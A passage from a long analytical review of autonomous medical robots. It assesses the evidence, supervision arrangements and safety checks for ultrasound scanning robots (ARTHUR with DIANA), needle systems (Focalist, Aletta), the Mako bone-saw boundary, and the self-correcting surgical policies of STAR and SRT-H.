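At Düsseldorf, an experienced rheumatologist had to correct DIANA's synovitis score by two or more grades in fewer than 5% of joints. Because the robot examined about 20 joints in each patient, even a low error rate per joint could affect many patients. If 5% of joints had errors this large and the errors were independent, 64% of patients would have at least one. At a rate of 2%, 33% of patients would. Errors probably cluster in certain patients, which would lower both percentages, but a doctor who skipped the check would still miss a large error fairly often.

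The 5% also excludes errors of one grade, although a change from grade 1 to grade 2 reclassifies a joint from normal to diseased. Sander and colleagues called osteophyte detection unsatisfactory and concluded that experienced examiners still had to evaluate the images in parallel and approve the results.

A trial in Copenhagen had less favourable results. In *Diagnostic performance and reliability of robotic ultrasonography and artificial intelligence-driven synovitis assessment*, Ammitzbøll-Danielsen, Østergaard and colleagues (2025) compared the robot with a human expert on 29 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 20 healthy people. Conditions favoured the robot because a trained nurse helped with every scan, positioning the hands and checking the gel, and the trial excluded people with severe deformities. The table shows the sum of the greyscale grades for all 22 joints, which has a maximum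 of 66.

| Median total greyscale score | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 10 | 3 |
| ARTHUR with DIANA, first scan | 18 | 16.5 |

The human expert's scores clearly separate ill and healthy participants, but the robot's scores barely do. The expert knew who was ill, which may have widened the gap in the human scores, but this does not explain why the robot scored healthy hands so high.

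Most of the excess came from the knuckles. The median total across the ten knuckles was 11 for healthy people, so at least half of them had a knuckle that DIANA graded 2 or higher. By the trial's definition, one such joint was enough for ultrasound to detect arthritis. The robot's overall accuracy was 59%. Labelling all 49 participants arthritic would have been equally accurate, because 29 of them had arthritis.

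Part of the problem is the rule that one positive joint makes the whole result positive. Weber and colleagues tested DIANA on images taken by human sonographers, and it correctly classed about 90% of the joints that had no significant synovitis. If each of 22 joints independently had a 10% chance of a false alarm, about nine in ten healthy people would have at least one and so be wrongly flagged. The rule doesn't explain the high totals. One possible cause is that DIANA's first stage outlines the joint lining and the cartilage together, which could make normal cartilage look like swelling if the robot's images differ from those DIANA was trained on.

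On the sonographers' images, DIANA's main weakness was missing disease, whereas ARTHUR and DIANA together had found too much of it in the other study. DIANA recognised only 46% of the joints that most experts graded 2 or 3 for thickening of the lining. Differences in software versions, patients and reference standards may all have contributed to the contrast between the studies, but that contrast is a good reason to test the robot and the software together. Weber and colleagues, whose team includes both of ROPCA's founders, had also removed poor images before the test, which no one does when the robot is used in a clinic.

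Ammitzbøll-Danielsen and colleagues also had the robot scan each patient twice in a row, and the two greyscale totals differed by more than one point in 62% of patients. A doctor who uses the total to judge whether a drug is working could mistake this variation for a change in the disease. The team concluded that the tested versions of ARTHUR and DIANA were "not yet ready" for daily clinical practice. Newer versions may do better, but a hospital should ask for results from the version it is buying.

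Approval by a doctor is not a perfect check either, because another doctor might well have approved a different score for the same image. Weber and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For thickening of the lining, kappa was 0.39 between DIANA and the experts, and only 0.36 to 0.47 among the experts themselves.

### "Fully autonomous", under supervision

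The FDA cleared ARTHUR on 18 June 2026 (K260190) and DIANA on 24 July, the latter according to a separate FDA *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) record. ROPCA announced both clearances on 26 August. The announcement, as published by Imaging Technology News, calls ARTHUR a "fully autonomous ultrasound robot". In the same announcement, the company's chief executive, Johannes Schaeferhoff, describes it as capturing images "under healthcare-professional supervision". In an earlier interview with MedicalExpo e-Magazine, he said that ARTHUR does "all the physical labor by itself, as well as the mental workload".

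The FDA cleared ARTHUR for a narrower use than those phrases suggest. DI Europe's *FDA Clears ROPCA's Automated Ultrasound Robot and AI Software* summarises the cleared use from FDA documentation. ARTHUR is an accessory to ultrasound machines that the FDA has already cleared. It is for adults whom doctors are investigating or monitoring for muscle, bone and joint diseases. Trained healthcare professionals must operate or supervise it in a healthcare facility.

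Both descriptions can be true, because a robot may choose every movement while a person supervises. In Qin and colleagues' terms, ARTHUR has a lot of engineering autonomy and much less diagnostic autonomy. But a hospital manager who reads "fully autonomous" could reasonably plan to leave the robot in an unstaffed waiting room, which the clearance doesn't cover.

DI Europe's summary also doesn't specify what "supervised" requires, including whether the supervisor must watch the probe, how far away they may be, and how many robots one person may supervise. These details affect how quickly someone can respond when something goes wrong. They also affect how far the clean safety record applies, since an observer watched every scan at Svendborg and a nurse helped with every scan in Copenhagen.

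### Who stops the scan and who reviews it

According to the Royal Berkshire hospital's leaflet, dated August 2026, ARTHUR performs the scan automatically while a member of staff is "around at all times" to help or answer questions. Patients who feel too uncomfortable can tell the staff, who will stop the scan. Afterwards, the doctor and the rheumatology team review the images, and someone discusses the results with the patient during an appointment or separately.

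ARTHUR therefore relies mainly on the patient to notice excessive force and on the staff to stop the scan. This addresses a problem that EmbodiedUS-FS does not, because a patient's report of pain leads directly to a stop. But it is slower than a button in the patient's free hand, like the one the volunteers held in the aorta study. If the patient takes two seconds to speak up and a nurse takes three seconds to reach the controls, the probe could keep pressing for five seconds. The accounts of the scan don't mention a strap, so the patient can presumably pull the hand away sooner, although pulling an inflamed finger from under the probe could also hurt.

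The arrangement also relies on the patient to judge what is normal. The leaflet describes the scan as painless, which is true for most people, but a patient who does feel pain may therefore blame their arthritis and keep quiet. Someone with reduced feeling in the fingers may not notice the pressure. An automatic force limit would protect both patients, which is another reason to find out its value.

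Clinical sign-off, the review after the scan, protects the patient from a different set of mistakes. A rheumatologist reviewing the images can see that the probe missed a joint, that too little gel left part of the picture dark, or that DIANA gave a healthy knuckle a grade of 3. The doctor can then correct the score or order another scan before anyone changes the patient's treatment. The review can take place days later because a wrong score does no harm until someone acts on it.

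The doctor's review comes too late to prevent a bruise or a painful squeeze. If the robot presses too hard on the third joint, the patient feels it at once, but the doctor sees the image only after the probe has touched the remaining 19. Even a perfect reviewer could protect only the next patient, and only if the images showed that something had gone wrong.

Ultrasound images may not show that the robot pressed too hard, because they contain no direct record of force and a joint can look sharp even when the probe is hurting the patient. Too much force could also mislead the doctor reviewing the images. At Duke, 10 N flattened some of the forearm vessels. If similar pressure squeezed blood out of the small vessels around an inflamed joint, the Doppler image would show less blood flow, and the doctor might conclude that the drugs were working. Storing the contact force with each image would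 let the doctor reject such a scan. Staff could also see which patients' hands the robot presses hardest and scan those patients manually next time.

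## Needle robots guided by ultrasound

A needle may injure the patient before anyone notices a mistake, whereas an ultrasound probe that presses too hard usually does no further harm once the robot lifts it away. *Effect of Early Tourniquet Release on Hemolysis in Emergency Department Phlebotomy*, a trial of ordinary blood draws, lists nerve injury, arterial puncture, bruising and fainting among the possible complications.

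Withdrawing the needle carries risks too. A needle in an artery partly plugs the hole it has made, so someone has to press on the spot when the needle comes out. If a doctor has just reached the inside of a kidney and the needle is pulled out, the doctor has to puncture the kidney again to get back in.

It isn't safe for the robot to hold the needle still either, because the patient can move. If the needle tip is in the middle of a vein 3 mm wide and the patient's arm slides 2 mm sideways, the tip goes through the vein wall.

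A shield for a needle robot would need different constraints once the needle is under the skin. The robot can move the needle sideways to line it up above the skin, but after insertion, sideways movement drags the shaft through tissue, so the shield should permit movement only along the needle's length. Clamping each axis separately would be dangerous because it changes the direction of travel.

### Focalist aims and the doctor pushes

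Focalist, made by the American company Mendaera, is a small robotic arm that clips onto a handheld ultrasound probe. The doctor selects a target on the live image, and the robot tilts a needle guide until it points there. The doctor then pushes the needle through the guide by hand. According to Mendaera's summary of the system, which Innolitics republished from FDA records, the robot sets and holds the needle's path, and the screen shows the path and an estimate of the needle's position.

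The robot's part of the job is mostly geometry. If the target is 60 mm deep and 30 mm to one side of the guide, the guide has to tilt by:

θ = arctan(30 / 60) = 27°

The needle travels 67 mm along this line. A 2-degree error in the angle would put the tip about 2.3 mm off target, which could be enough to miss a small vein.

Focalist does not correct for bending, so the needle can miss even when its angle is perfect. The position on the screen is an estimate based on the needle's movement through the guide. If a thin needle bends in the tissue, the screen can show it heading for the target while the real tip goes elsewhere. The doctor has to find the tip in the ultrasound image and check that it is following the line.

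Before pushing the needle, the doctor also has to check that the target is correct and that nothing important lies in the way. The touchscreen gives the user a green light, according to Fierce Biotech's *Mendaera scores FDA clearance for handheld robotic needle delivery system*, but the FDA summary doesn't describe a lock that holds the needle back without it. The doctor confirms the puncture by pushing, and keeps confirming it throughout, since the needle stops when the hand stops.

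If the patient moves, the doctor can separate the needle from the guide and remove the robot and probe, leaving the needle in place. The needle therefore does not have to be withdrawn immediately or held rigidly.

The FDA cleared Focalist in July 2025 because it was substantially equivalent to an existing product, a needle guide that the doctor sets by hand. Mendaera supplied bench tests, an animal study and user tests in simulated procedures, but no clinical data. That comparison with the existing guide would be much harder to defend for a robot that inserted the needle itself.

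### Sixty successes in 61 procedures

A prospective feasibility study, published in the *World Journal of Urology* in July 2026, tested Mendaera's Focalist system. Eleven doctors used it to reach organs and blood vessels and to give injections for pain. They were first-time users with 45 minutes of training, according to Imaging Technology News' *Clinical Data Validates Handheld Robotic System Across Urology, Anesthesiology and Nephrology* (2026). Mendaera's announcement, carried in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Peer-Reviewed Study Reports 98% Technical Success Rate for Mendaera's Focalist™ System*, reports technical success in 60 of 61 procedures and no device-related adverse events.

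One failure in 61 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 91%. With no adverse events in 61 procedures, the upper bound on the true adverse event rate is 4.8%.

Mendaera's announcement doesn't mention who funded the study. The company did sponsor a study of the same three kinds of procedure, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Feasibility of Robotic Instrument Guidance System to Perform Safe Ultrasound-Guided Percutaneous Procedures*. It was run at one centre and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same doctors would have done as well without the robot. It may be the study in the journal, but the register lists 46 patients. If they are the same study, some patients probably had more than one procedure, and the bound on adverse events should be based on 46 people, which raises it to 6.3%.

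The registered study also excluded many of the harder cases, such as emergencies and people with a body mass index above 35, a previous failed attempt at the same procedure, or known abnormalities of the target organ.

Urologists at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona had less success with Focalist in patients they had not selected for the robot. They used it for ten kidney punctures in August and September 2025 and reached the target in eight, six of them at the first attempt. One failure involved complex anatomy and the other a kidney that was rotated and unusually high. The registered study might have excluded both patients. The path the system suggested was not always the best one, so the doctor's check before pushing the needle served as a safeguard.

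In both failures the doctors stopped using the robot. They finished one puncture with ordinary ultrasound. In the other, they switched to X-rays after ordinary ultrasound also failed. Escalation is quick with Focalist because the person who takes over is already holding the needle.

The success rate in the Mayo results was 80% if later attempts count and 60% if only the first does, so "technical success" needs a definition. Mendaera's announcement doesn't specify which attempts count towards the 60 successes.

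### Aletta chooses the vein

Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro, draws blood from the arm without a person touching the needle. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The authorisation covers use on adults in outpatient settings, under a supervisor trained in drawing blood. Aletta had been approved in Europe about two years earlier, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM.

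A phlebotomist starts each session. Aletta gives the patient instructions for positioning the arm, and the patient or the supervisor presses a button. Aletta then looks for a vein using near-infrared light and ultrasound. Luuk Giesen, one of the trial's researchers, told Clinical Chemistry that Doppler ultrasound shows the direction of blood flow, which helps to distinguish a vein from an artery. Epocrates reports that Aletta inserts the needle only if the vein meets criteria for size, depth and orientation. It then fills the tubes, disposes of the needle and applies a bandage.

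If Aletta finds no suitable vein, it does not attempt a puncture. If the patient moves too much during the draw, the needle automatically detaches and the draw stops. Other sensors can pause the machine and alert the supervisor. The FDA doesn't say how much movement triggers a stop or whether the detached needle stays in the arm. If it does stay in, the supervisor may have to remove it from a moving patient.

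### Refusals and missed veins

The main trial, published in *Clinical Chemistry*, took place at three Dutch hospitals. Aletta assessed 1,743 patients, found no suitable vein in 110 of them, and drew blood at the first attempt from 94.5% of the other 1,633. Trained American phlebotomists succeed at the first attempt in 93% to 97% of cases, according to Epocrates.

This comparison favours the robot because it leaves out the patients Aletta refused. If they are included, Aletta collected blood from 88.5% of patients. A hospital would care more about the combined success rate of the robot and phlebotomist. Phlebotomists typically succeed at the first attempt in 75% to 85% of people with difficult veins. If they collected blood from 80% of the 110 refused patients, the combined rate would be 93.6%, near the bottom of the human range.

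Aletta's 92.7% success rate among people who described their own veins as difficult calls for the same caution. It is much higher than the manual rate, but it excludes people the robot turned away because they had no suitable vein. If the robot had turned away 15% of this group, it would have collected blood from 79% of the whole group, which is within the range for phlebotomists.

In *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot*, another blood-drawing robot rejected far fewer people, but staff had already excluded 164 people with tattoos or scars.

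| | Aletta | The other robot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 1,743 | 6,016 |
| Refused by the robot | 110 (6.3%) | 50 (0.8%) |
| Punctured | 1,633 | 5,966 |
| Successful, of those punctured | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Successful, of those assessed | 88.5% | 93.6% |

Both robots missed in 5% to 6% of punctures. Aletta refused more often without a noticeably better success rate, but its patients may have had more difficult veins. A designer has good reason to accept some unnecessary refusals, because a refusal delays the patient by only a few minutes, while a missed vein means a second needle.

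Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of Aletta's draws, and all were mild. None of the 1,633 patients had a serious event, so the upper bound on the serious event rate is 0.18%, or about one in 540, much lower than the bound from the Focalist study. The first-attempt success rate was about the same, at 95%, in an earlier phase with 609 participants, according to HLTH Community's *AI, Robot* (2024). Medical Device Network's *Vitestro's robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints* reports that 1.3% of participants in that phase, or about eight people, had mild adverse events.

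The FDA describes Aletta's success rate as comparable to or better than that of trained phlebotomists "when it proceeds with a stick". That qualification is accurate, but a reader could easily miss how many cases the rate excludes by counting only those in which the robot inserts the needle.

### One supervisor for three robots

One phlebotomist may oversee up to three Alettas. The phlebotomist starts each session, responds to alerts, confirms that the tubes are in the correct order and checks afterwards that they are full. Someone also has to draw blood from the patients the robot refuses or fails to puncture.

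Suppose each of three robots handles a patient every five minutes, or 36 patients an hour in total. At the trial's rates, about four would need a manual draw, two because Aletta found no vein and two because it missed. According to Medical Device Network, a manual draw takes five minutes, including looking up the test order. The supervisor would spend about 20 minutes of every hour drawing blood by hand while the other robots might be putting needles into people. If one of those robots paused and signalled for help, the supervisor would have to leave one patient to attend to another. A second phlebotomist would solve this but would reduce the saving in staff.

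Albert reports in the laboratory magazine CAP Today that a planned Mayo Clinic study of Aletta will probably have one supervisor for each robot. The study could test whether the robot finds veins in American patients, but not how quickly a supervisor responds when watching three robots.

### The last decision before the skin

The last human decision comes later with Focalist than with Aletta. A doctor using Focalist sees the target and the planned path before pushing the needle, whereas the person who presses Aletta's button agrees to a puncture before the robot has chosen a vein.

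| | Focalist | Aletta |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target? | The doctor | The robot |
| Last human decision before puncture | Pushing the needle along the displayed path | Pressing the start button, before the robot selects a vein |
| Who advances the needle? | The doctor | The robot |
| No suitable path or vein | The doctor chooses another method | The robot refuses and a phlebotomist takes over |
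| First puncture fails | The doctor decides whether to retry, change the path or change the method | No published rule for routine use |

Both arrangements count as human confirmation, because the needle doesn't enter the skin until someone acts. But nobody has to approve the vein that Aletta's software chooses, so its confirmation step can't catch an error such as mistaking an artery for a vein. The patient depends on the software to choose correctly, and the trial is the main evidence that it does.

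Vitestro could add a second confirmation by showing the supervisor the chosen vein and waiting for approval. At ten seconds per patient, approvals would take the supervisor six minutes an hour with three busy robots. The extra step would help only if the supervisor could judge the image and had time to look at it properly.

Some experimental devices fall between the two designs. *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology* describes AI-GUIDE, which clips onto an ultrasound probe, finds the large vein in the groin, and inserts the needle automatically. A person holds the device but doesn't control the needle's depth by hand. So far, researchers have tested it only in preclinical models. *Artificial Intelligence and Sensing Technologies for Vascular Access in Hemodialysis* reports that a power-assisted device used in dialysis patients succeeded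 on the first attempt in six of seven procedures. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 42% to almost 100%.

### When the first puncture fails

A robot that has lost an ultrasound image can try again from the bottom of the escalation ladder with little risk, but each retry with a needle may puncture the patient again. When Aletta refuses to draw blood, the patient goes to a phlebotomist without having been punctured. The FDA doesn't describe what happens when Aletta inserts the needle and gets no blood.

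The trial's register entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing*, describes a phase in which a patient could have a second robotic draw if the first had to be repeated. The entry doesn't specify whether the robot would use the same vein, another vein or the other arm, or whether a person had to approve the second attempt.

A second robotic attempt would probably succeed less often than the first, because patients in whom the robot has already missed are likely to have more difficult veins than average. The main trial had about 90 failed first attempts. If a second robotic attempt worked in 80% of these patients, 72 would avoid a manual draw, but the other 18 would need at least a third attempt, by a phlebotomist. The tourniquet trial counts more than two attempts as a complication in itself. Sending patients to a phlebotomist after one failed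 robotic attempt would allow one manual attempt within that limit.

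## Surgical robots with cutting boundaries, approved plans and self-correction

A surgical mistake can be permanent, whereas a missed vein usually means a bruise and a second needle. Bone removed by a saw can't be put back, and cutting the wrong duct may require major repair surgery. The protection therefore has to work before the cut. Designers have tried limiting where the saw can go, asking a person to approve the plan, and training the robot to notice and correct its own mistakes.

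### A boundary for the bone saw

Mako, a robotic arm made by Stryker, helps surgeons replace worn knees and hips. In a knee replacement, the surgeon saws off the damaged ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and fits an artificial joint. The arm holds the saw, and the surgeon moves it by hand. An FDA summary republished by Innolitics describes the arm as "passively constraining" the work with "software-defined spatial boundaries". If the arm is viewed as a safety shield, its constraint set is a region of space, and the commands come from the surgeon's hand instead of a controller.

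The cutting boundary is based on a surgical plan. Software builds a 3D model of the knee from a CT scan, and the surgeon chooses the implant's size and position, which determine where the cuts go. During the operation, the surgeon checks the plan against the patient's actual anatomy and adjusts it, according to *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*.

Next, the software has to find out where the real bones are, a step called registration. The surgeon pins a tracker to each bone so that a camera can follow it, then touches points on the knee with a handheld probe. *Surgical Technique for Complementing Robotic-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty in Middle-Aged Patients* describes how this produces a surface map, which the software matches to the CT scan. A common way to match the two is to look for the rotation R and shift t that bring the touched points closest to the surface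 of the model:

(R, t) = arg min Σ dist(R x_i + t, S)²

Here x_i is the position of touched point i, measured from the tracker, S is the surface of the bone in the CT model, and dist is the distance from a point to that surface. The software can use R and t to transfer the boundary from the scan to the patient. The trackers move with the bones, so if someone shifts the leg, the boundary moves with it.

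When the blade reaches the boundary, the arm resists. A feature called AccuStop also beeps, vibrates and changes the colours on the screen, and the system can shut off the saw.

### When the boundary is in the wrong place

The arm enforces whatever boundary the registration produces. Suppose the surgeon presses the probe too hard on one side of the knee, and it sinks 1 mm into damaged cartilage. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* shows this as the wrong way to register a knee, and light touches as the right way. If the two sides are 50 mm apart and the points on the other side are accurate, the model tilts by:

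arctan(1 / 50) = 1.1°

The planned cuts on that bone tilt by the same angle, and the arm stops the saw exactly at the tilted boundary. No alarm sounds, and the operation log would record that the blade never left the permitted region.

Checking the quality of the fit may not reveal the problem either, because the touched points themselves are wrong and the tilted model can lie very close to them.

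To detect a knocked tracker, surgeons fix a small marker, called a checkpoint, in each bone and touch it again later with the probe. If the tracker has been knocked, the checkpoint appears to have moved. But this check would miss an error caused by the probe sinking into cartilage, because that doesn't disturb the tracker or the checkpoint. The surgeon could catch that error by touching a few fresh points with less pressure before cutting, or by noticing that the blade is lining up in an odd place.

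A test of the arm alone would therefore miss an important part of the error. For Mako's partial knee software, another FDA summary on Innolitics describes a system accuracy test that combines the results for registration with those for cutting. If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, their combined size is:

√(r² + c²)

With a registration error r of 1 mm and a cutting error c of 0.5 mm, the total error is 1.12 mm. Halving the cutting error would reduce the total only to 1.03 mm. Once the arm keeps closely to its cutting boundary, nearly all further improvement must come from reducing registration error.

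The boundary also does not cover most of what a surgeon wants to protect. The trackers follow bones, so the boundary does not protect a ligament that slips into the saw's permitted region. The pitfalls paper describes care of the soft tissues as one of the most important points for surgeons, and it shows curved retractors holding tissue out of the way during the cut.

### Accuracy and injuries with Mako

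*Robotic Total Knee Replacement*, a study of two ways of aligning the implant, cites earlier evidence that Mako carries out the plan to within about 1°. This accuracy matters because a badly aligned implant can work loose. *Comparison of the efficacy and safety of MAKO robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty* cites an analysis of 115 patients in which 24% of implants loosened when the leg's axis was off by more than 3°, compared with 3% when it was within 3°.

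If errors after careful registration follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1°, only about 0.3% of knees would be off by more than 3°. If the sunken probe adds a tilt of 1.1° in the same plane, the share rises to about 3%. Most of the affected knees would still be within the limit, so a hospital could make the mistake repeatedly without noticing.

Evidence on soft-tissue injury is more limited. *Robotic Total Knee Replacement* reports no soft-tissue damage, no fractures and no operations that surgeons had to finish manually because of complications. However, both groups had robotic surgery, so the study can't show whether manual surgery would have injured more people. The paper cites other work for the claim that Mako damages less soft tissue than manual techniques.

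The clinical evidence for the 2015 clearance of Mako's total knee software, also summarised on Innolitics, relied on a comparison with published complication rates for manual surgery. This is weaker than a randomised trial because the patients, surgeons and definitions of a complication may differ. The evidence included three adverse events possibly related to the device and one unanticipated event, an object left inside a patient, which a cutting boundary can't prevent. The pitfalls paper warns surgeons to keep the "extra" implants in mind throughout the operation, presumably meaning the trackers and checkpoints they have to remove at the end.

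The pins that hold the trackers can cause complications, including infection, fracture and damage to nerves or blood vessels. Conventional manual surgery doesn't need these pins. According to *Effectiveness of Periarticular Pin Tracker Placement Through a Single Main Incision*, a study of 7,336 cases found pin complications in 1.4%, or about 100. If the boundary prevented one ligament injury in every 100 operations, it would prevent slightly fewer complications than the pins caused, although a cut ligament is usually worse than an infected pin site.

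The FDA cleared updated versions of the total knee software in April 2025 and February 2026. The summary for the 2025 version, on Innolitics, lists non-clinical tests, including tests of registration and cutting accuracy. Those tests are appropriate for a software change, but they can't measure how often a busy surgeon presses too hard with the probe.

### STAR and the approved stitching plan

Intestine stretches and slides, so a boundary from an old scan is of little use for stitching it. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) made its plan during the operation. In pig experiments that Saeidi and colleagues published in 2022, it joined two ends of intestine through small incisions. Its software proposed suture plans, an operator chose one, and the robot then stitched. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* describes this approval as the only thing STAR needed from a person.

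*Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* explains that STAR's planning used a neural network to locate the points where the join should start and end. STAR also relied on 3D imaging, near-infrared markers on the tissue and a state machine, which is a hand-written list of stages with rules for moving between them.

The animal experiments involved four pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that, in a controlled setting, STAR spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, with 0.34 "hesitancies" per stitch.

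The smallest counts that fit both figures are 57 correct stitches out of 86, and 29 hesitancies. If a hesitancy means one extra attempt, each of the 29 missed stitches needed exactly one correction. That would work out to about 21 stitches and seven corrections per pig.

The first-attempt rate does not measure how often people intervened, because either the robot or the operator could make a second attempt. If people stepped in only after a miss, they helped with anywhere from none to about a third of the stitches. The rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how autonomous the robot was and whether a surgeon could do something else while it worked.

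About one stitch in three went wrong at first, even though the operator had approved the plan. The operator could reject a plan with stitches too far apart, but couldn't foresee how the intestine would move as the needle pulled on it, so corrections during the stitching had to account for that movement.

STAR is now mainly of historical interest. Newer surgical robots learn from recordings of people operating and don't need markers on the tissue. But STAR could show an operator the whole row of stitches before the needle moved. Its successor generates about two seconds of movement at a time, so a surgeon could approve little in advance beyond the name of the next step.

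### Two networks and a correction flag

That successor is SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University worked on both robots. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, used it for part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the two tubes that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery.

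SRT-H has two policies, which are neural networks that choose what to do based on camera images. The high-level policy outputs a task instruction (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a corrective instruction (such as "move the right gripper away from me") and a correction flag. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise. It then generates the movements of the robot's arms.

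According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy processes the five most recent images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, every three seconds. The low-level policy also uses images from cameras on the robot's wrists. A surgeon can give spoken corrections too, according to The Robot Report.

The *SRT-H* project website has videos of the robot recovering from mistakes. In one, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to one. In another, the applier overshoots the tube and comes back. The robot corrects these errors locally, whereas the language model in EmbodiedUS-FS responds to failure mainly by replanning.

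People taught the robot to recover from mistakes by demonstrating how. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which includes more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. In some, the person at the controls started with the instruments in the wrong place and then corrected them. Krieger said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team had to predict the small mistakes the robot might make and add them to the training data by hand.

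### Eight gallbladders outside the body

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen in training. It completed the procedure on all eight without human intervention.

Each procedure had 17 steps. The robot grasped the gallbladder, then placed three clips on the left tube and cut it, returning to a starting position after each clip and the cut. It then did the same on the right tube. The whole test required 48 clips and 16 cuts, or six clips and two cuts per gallbladder.

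SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In a small comparison, it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were smoother. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so they could intervene if something went wrong.

With no failures in eight gallbladder procedures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 31%. For 99% of 17-step procedures to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.94% of the time, and eight procedures are far too few to establish that.

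The robot made its decisions and movements "without human intervention", but people still loaded the clips and changed the tools. The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so the tissue didn't bleed or move with breathing. In a separate demonstration, the team used red dye to imitate blood, and SRT-H coped with the unfamiliar colour. Unlike dye, blood from a bleeding artery can hide the tube again a second after someone wipes it away.

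For the training data, people also did the dissection that exposes the two tubes. Hansen and colleagues left out about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. They don't say how they chose the eight test organs. If SRT-H was never trained on crossed tubes, someone at the hospital would need to recognise them before the robot started.

### Live animals in 2026

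In July 2025, Krieger said that operating on live pigs was the team's next step. Since then, the most relevant live-animal experiment has come from another group, in Seoul. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned policy that removed the appendix from live rabbits. (Humanoid robots also took part in two gallbladder removals on live pigs, in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), but a surgeon controlled them.)

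Yee and colleagues trained their policy on 849 demonstrations from four rabbits and tested it on four others. It completed three of the four operations, including the final cut with an electrically heated instrument. The exact 95% confidence interval for this success rate is 19% to 99%. All four rabbits survived the week of observation after surgery.

The fourth operation failed before the policy had moved anything. One arm started close to its joint limits, and a separate governor in the controller aborted the run. The stop came early enough to be safe because the robot had not yet touched the tissue. The surgeon completed the procedure by hand.

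In the other three, the surgeon pressed a key to move from one phase to the next (approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, and cutting). A neural network was supposed to decide when to change phase, but its choice matched the surgeon's at only 24.6% of the steps, about as often as a random choice among the four phases would. The network had been trained on images from a different endoscope. In earlier tests on a dead rabbit, it had typically jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds, and by design it could not return to an earlier one.

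A robot that believes it has reached the cutting phase is dangerous if that belief is enough to turn on the current. Yee and colleagues required five conditions first:

- The policy's request for current exceeds a threshold.
- The policy makes the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument are closed.
- The system is armed.
- An operator interlock permits the current.

The first two conditions depend on the policy. They can filter out a brief fluctuation, but a policy that has misidentified the bowel as the appendix will probably repeat its request. The interlock and the armed state let people block the current whatever the policy requests. The third condition prevents current from flowing through open jaws, and the jaws were closed during all 10.8 seconds of cutting. None of the five conditions identifies the tissue between the jaws, so the surgeon watching the screen still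 had to do that.

The surgeon also compared the instruments' starting position with the range in the demonstrations. In two of the three completed operations, only four of the six measurements were inside that range, and the policy took over anyway. Both operations went well, but a hospital would need to decide in advance whether starting outside the range blocks the robot or only produces a warning.

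### When the same system makes and judges the error

SRT-H's self-corrections clearly helped it finish the task. It made about six in each of eight procedures, or about 48 in total. If each corrected mistake would have ruined the procedure, and the robot missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 6%. That is respectable for a first test, but it applies only to mistakes like the ones in the training data.

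Self-correction fails when the robot doesn't detect its mistake. Both policies learned from the same team's demonstrations on similar organs, and both rely on the endoscope. If glare makes the wrong tube look like the right one, the low-level policy may move towards it and the high-level policy may not detect the error. Suppose the robot picks the wrong tube in 1% of procedures, and the high-level policy misses 5% of errors on average. If these failures are independent, the robot cuts the wrong tube in one procedure in 2,000. If the glare that causes the wrong choice also makes the high-level policy miss it every time, the rate is one in 100.

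The instructions make this worse, because they refer to the "left tube" and the "right tube". Hansen and colleagues write that the left one is typically the cystic duct. In a patient whose anatomy is reversed, the robot could place every clip neatly on the left tube, as instructed, and never raise its correction flag.

The published accuracy figures don't show how well SRT-H detects errors. Its high-level policy predicted the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but if only 5% of the test images needed a correction, a policy that never raised the flag would also score 95%. A more useful figure would be the share of real errors it flagged, reported separately for harmless errors and those that would injure a patient.

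When the high-level policy chose a corrective instruction, it picked the right one of 18 options 70% of the time. A wrong choice usually does little harm while the jaws are open, because the policy can try again three seconds later. If successive choices were independent, it would be wrong twice in a row 9% of the time. But the camera may show almost the same picture at the second attempt, so the real figure could be much closer to 30%.

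A policy can score better on recorded demonstrations while behaving more dangerously. While designing their policy, Yee and colleagues retrained progressively more layers of the network that processes the images. The average error in predicting the surgeon's movements fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which the policy forced an instrument too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A learned judge that scores well on old recordings could have the same weakness.

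Self-correction is therefore best counted as part of the robot's skill. It reduces the number of errors left when the robot cuts, and a safety estimate should include that benefit in the robot's error rate. Also counting it as an independent safety layer would assume that the two policies fail for different reasons, which nobody has shown.

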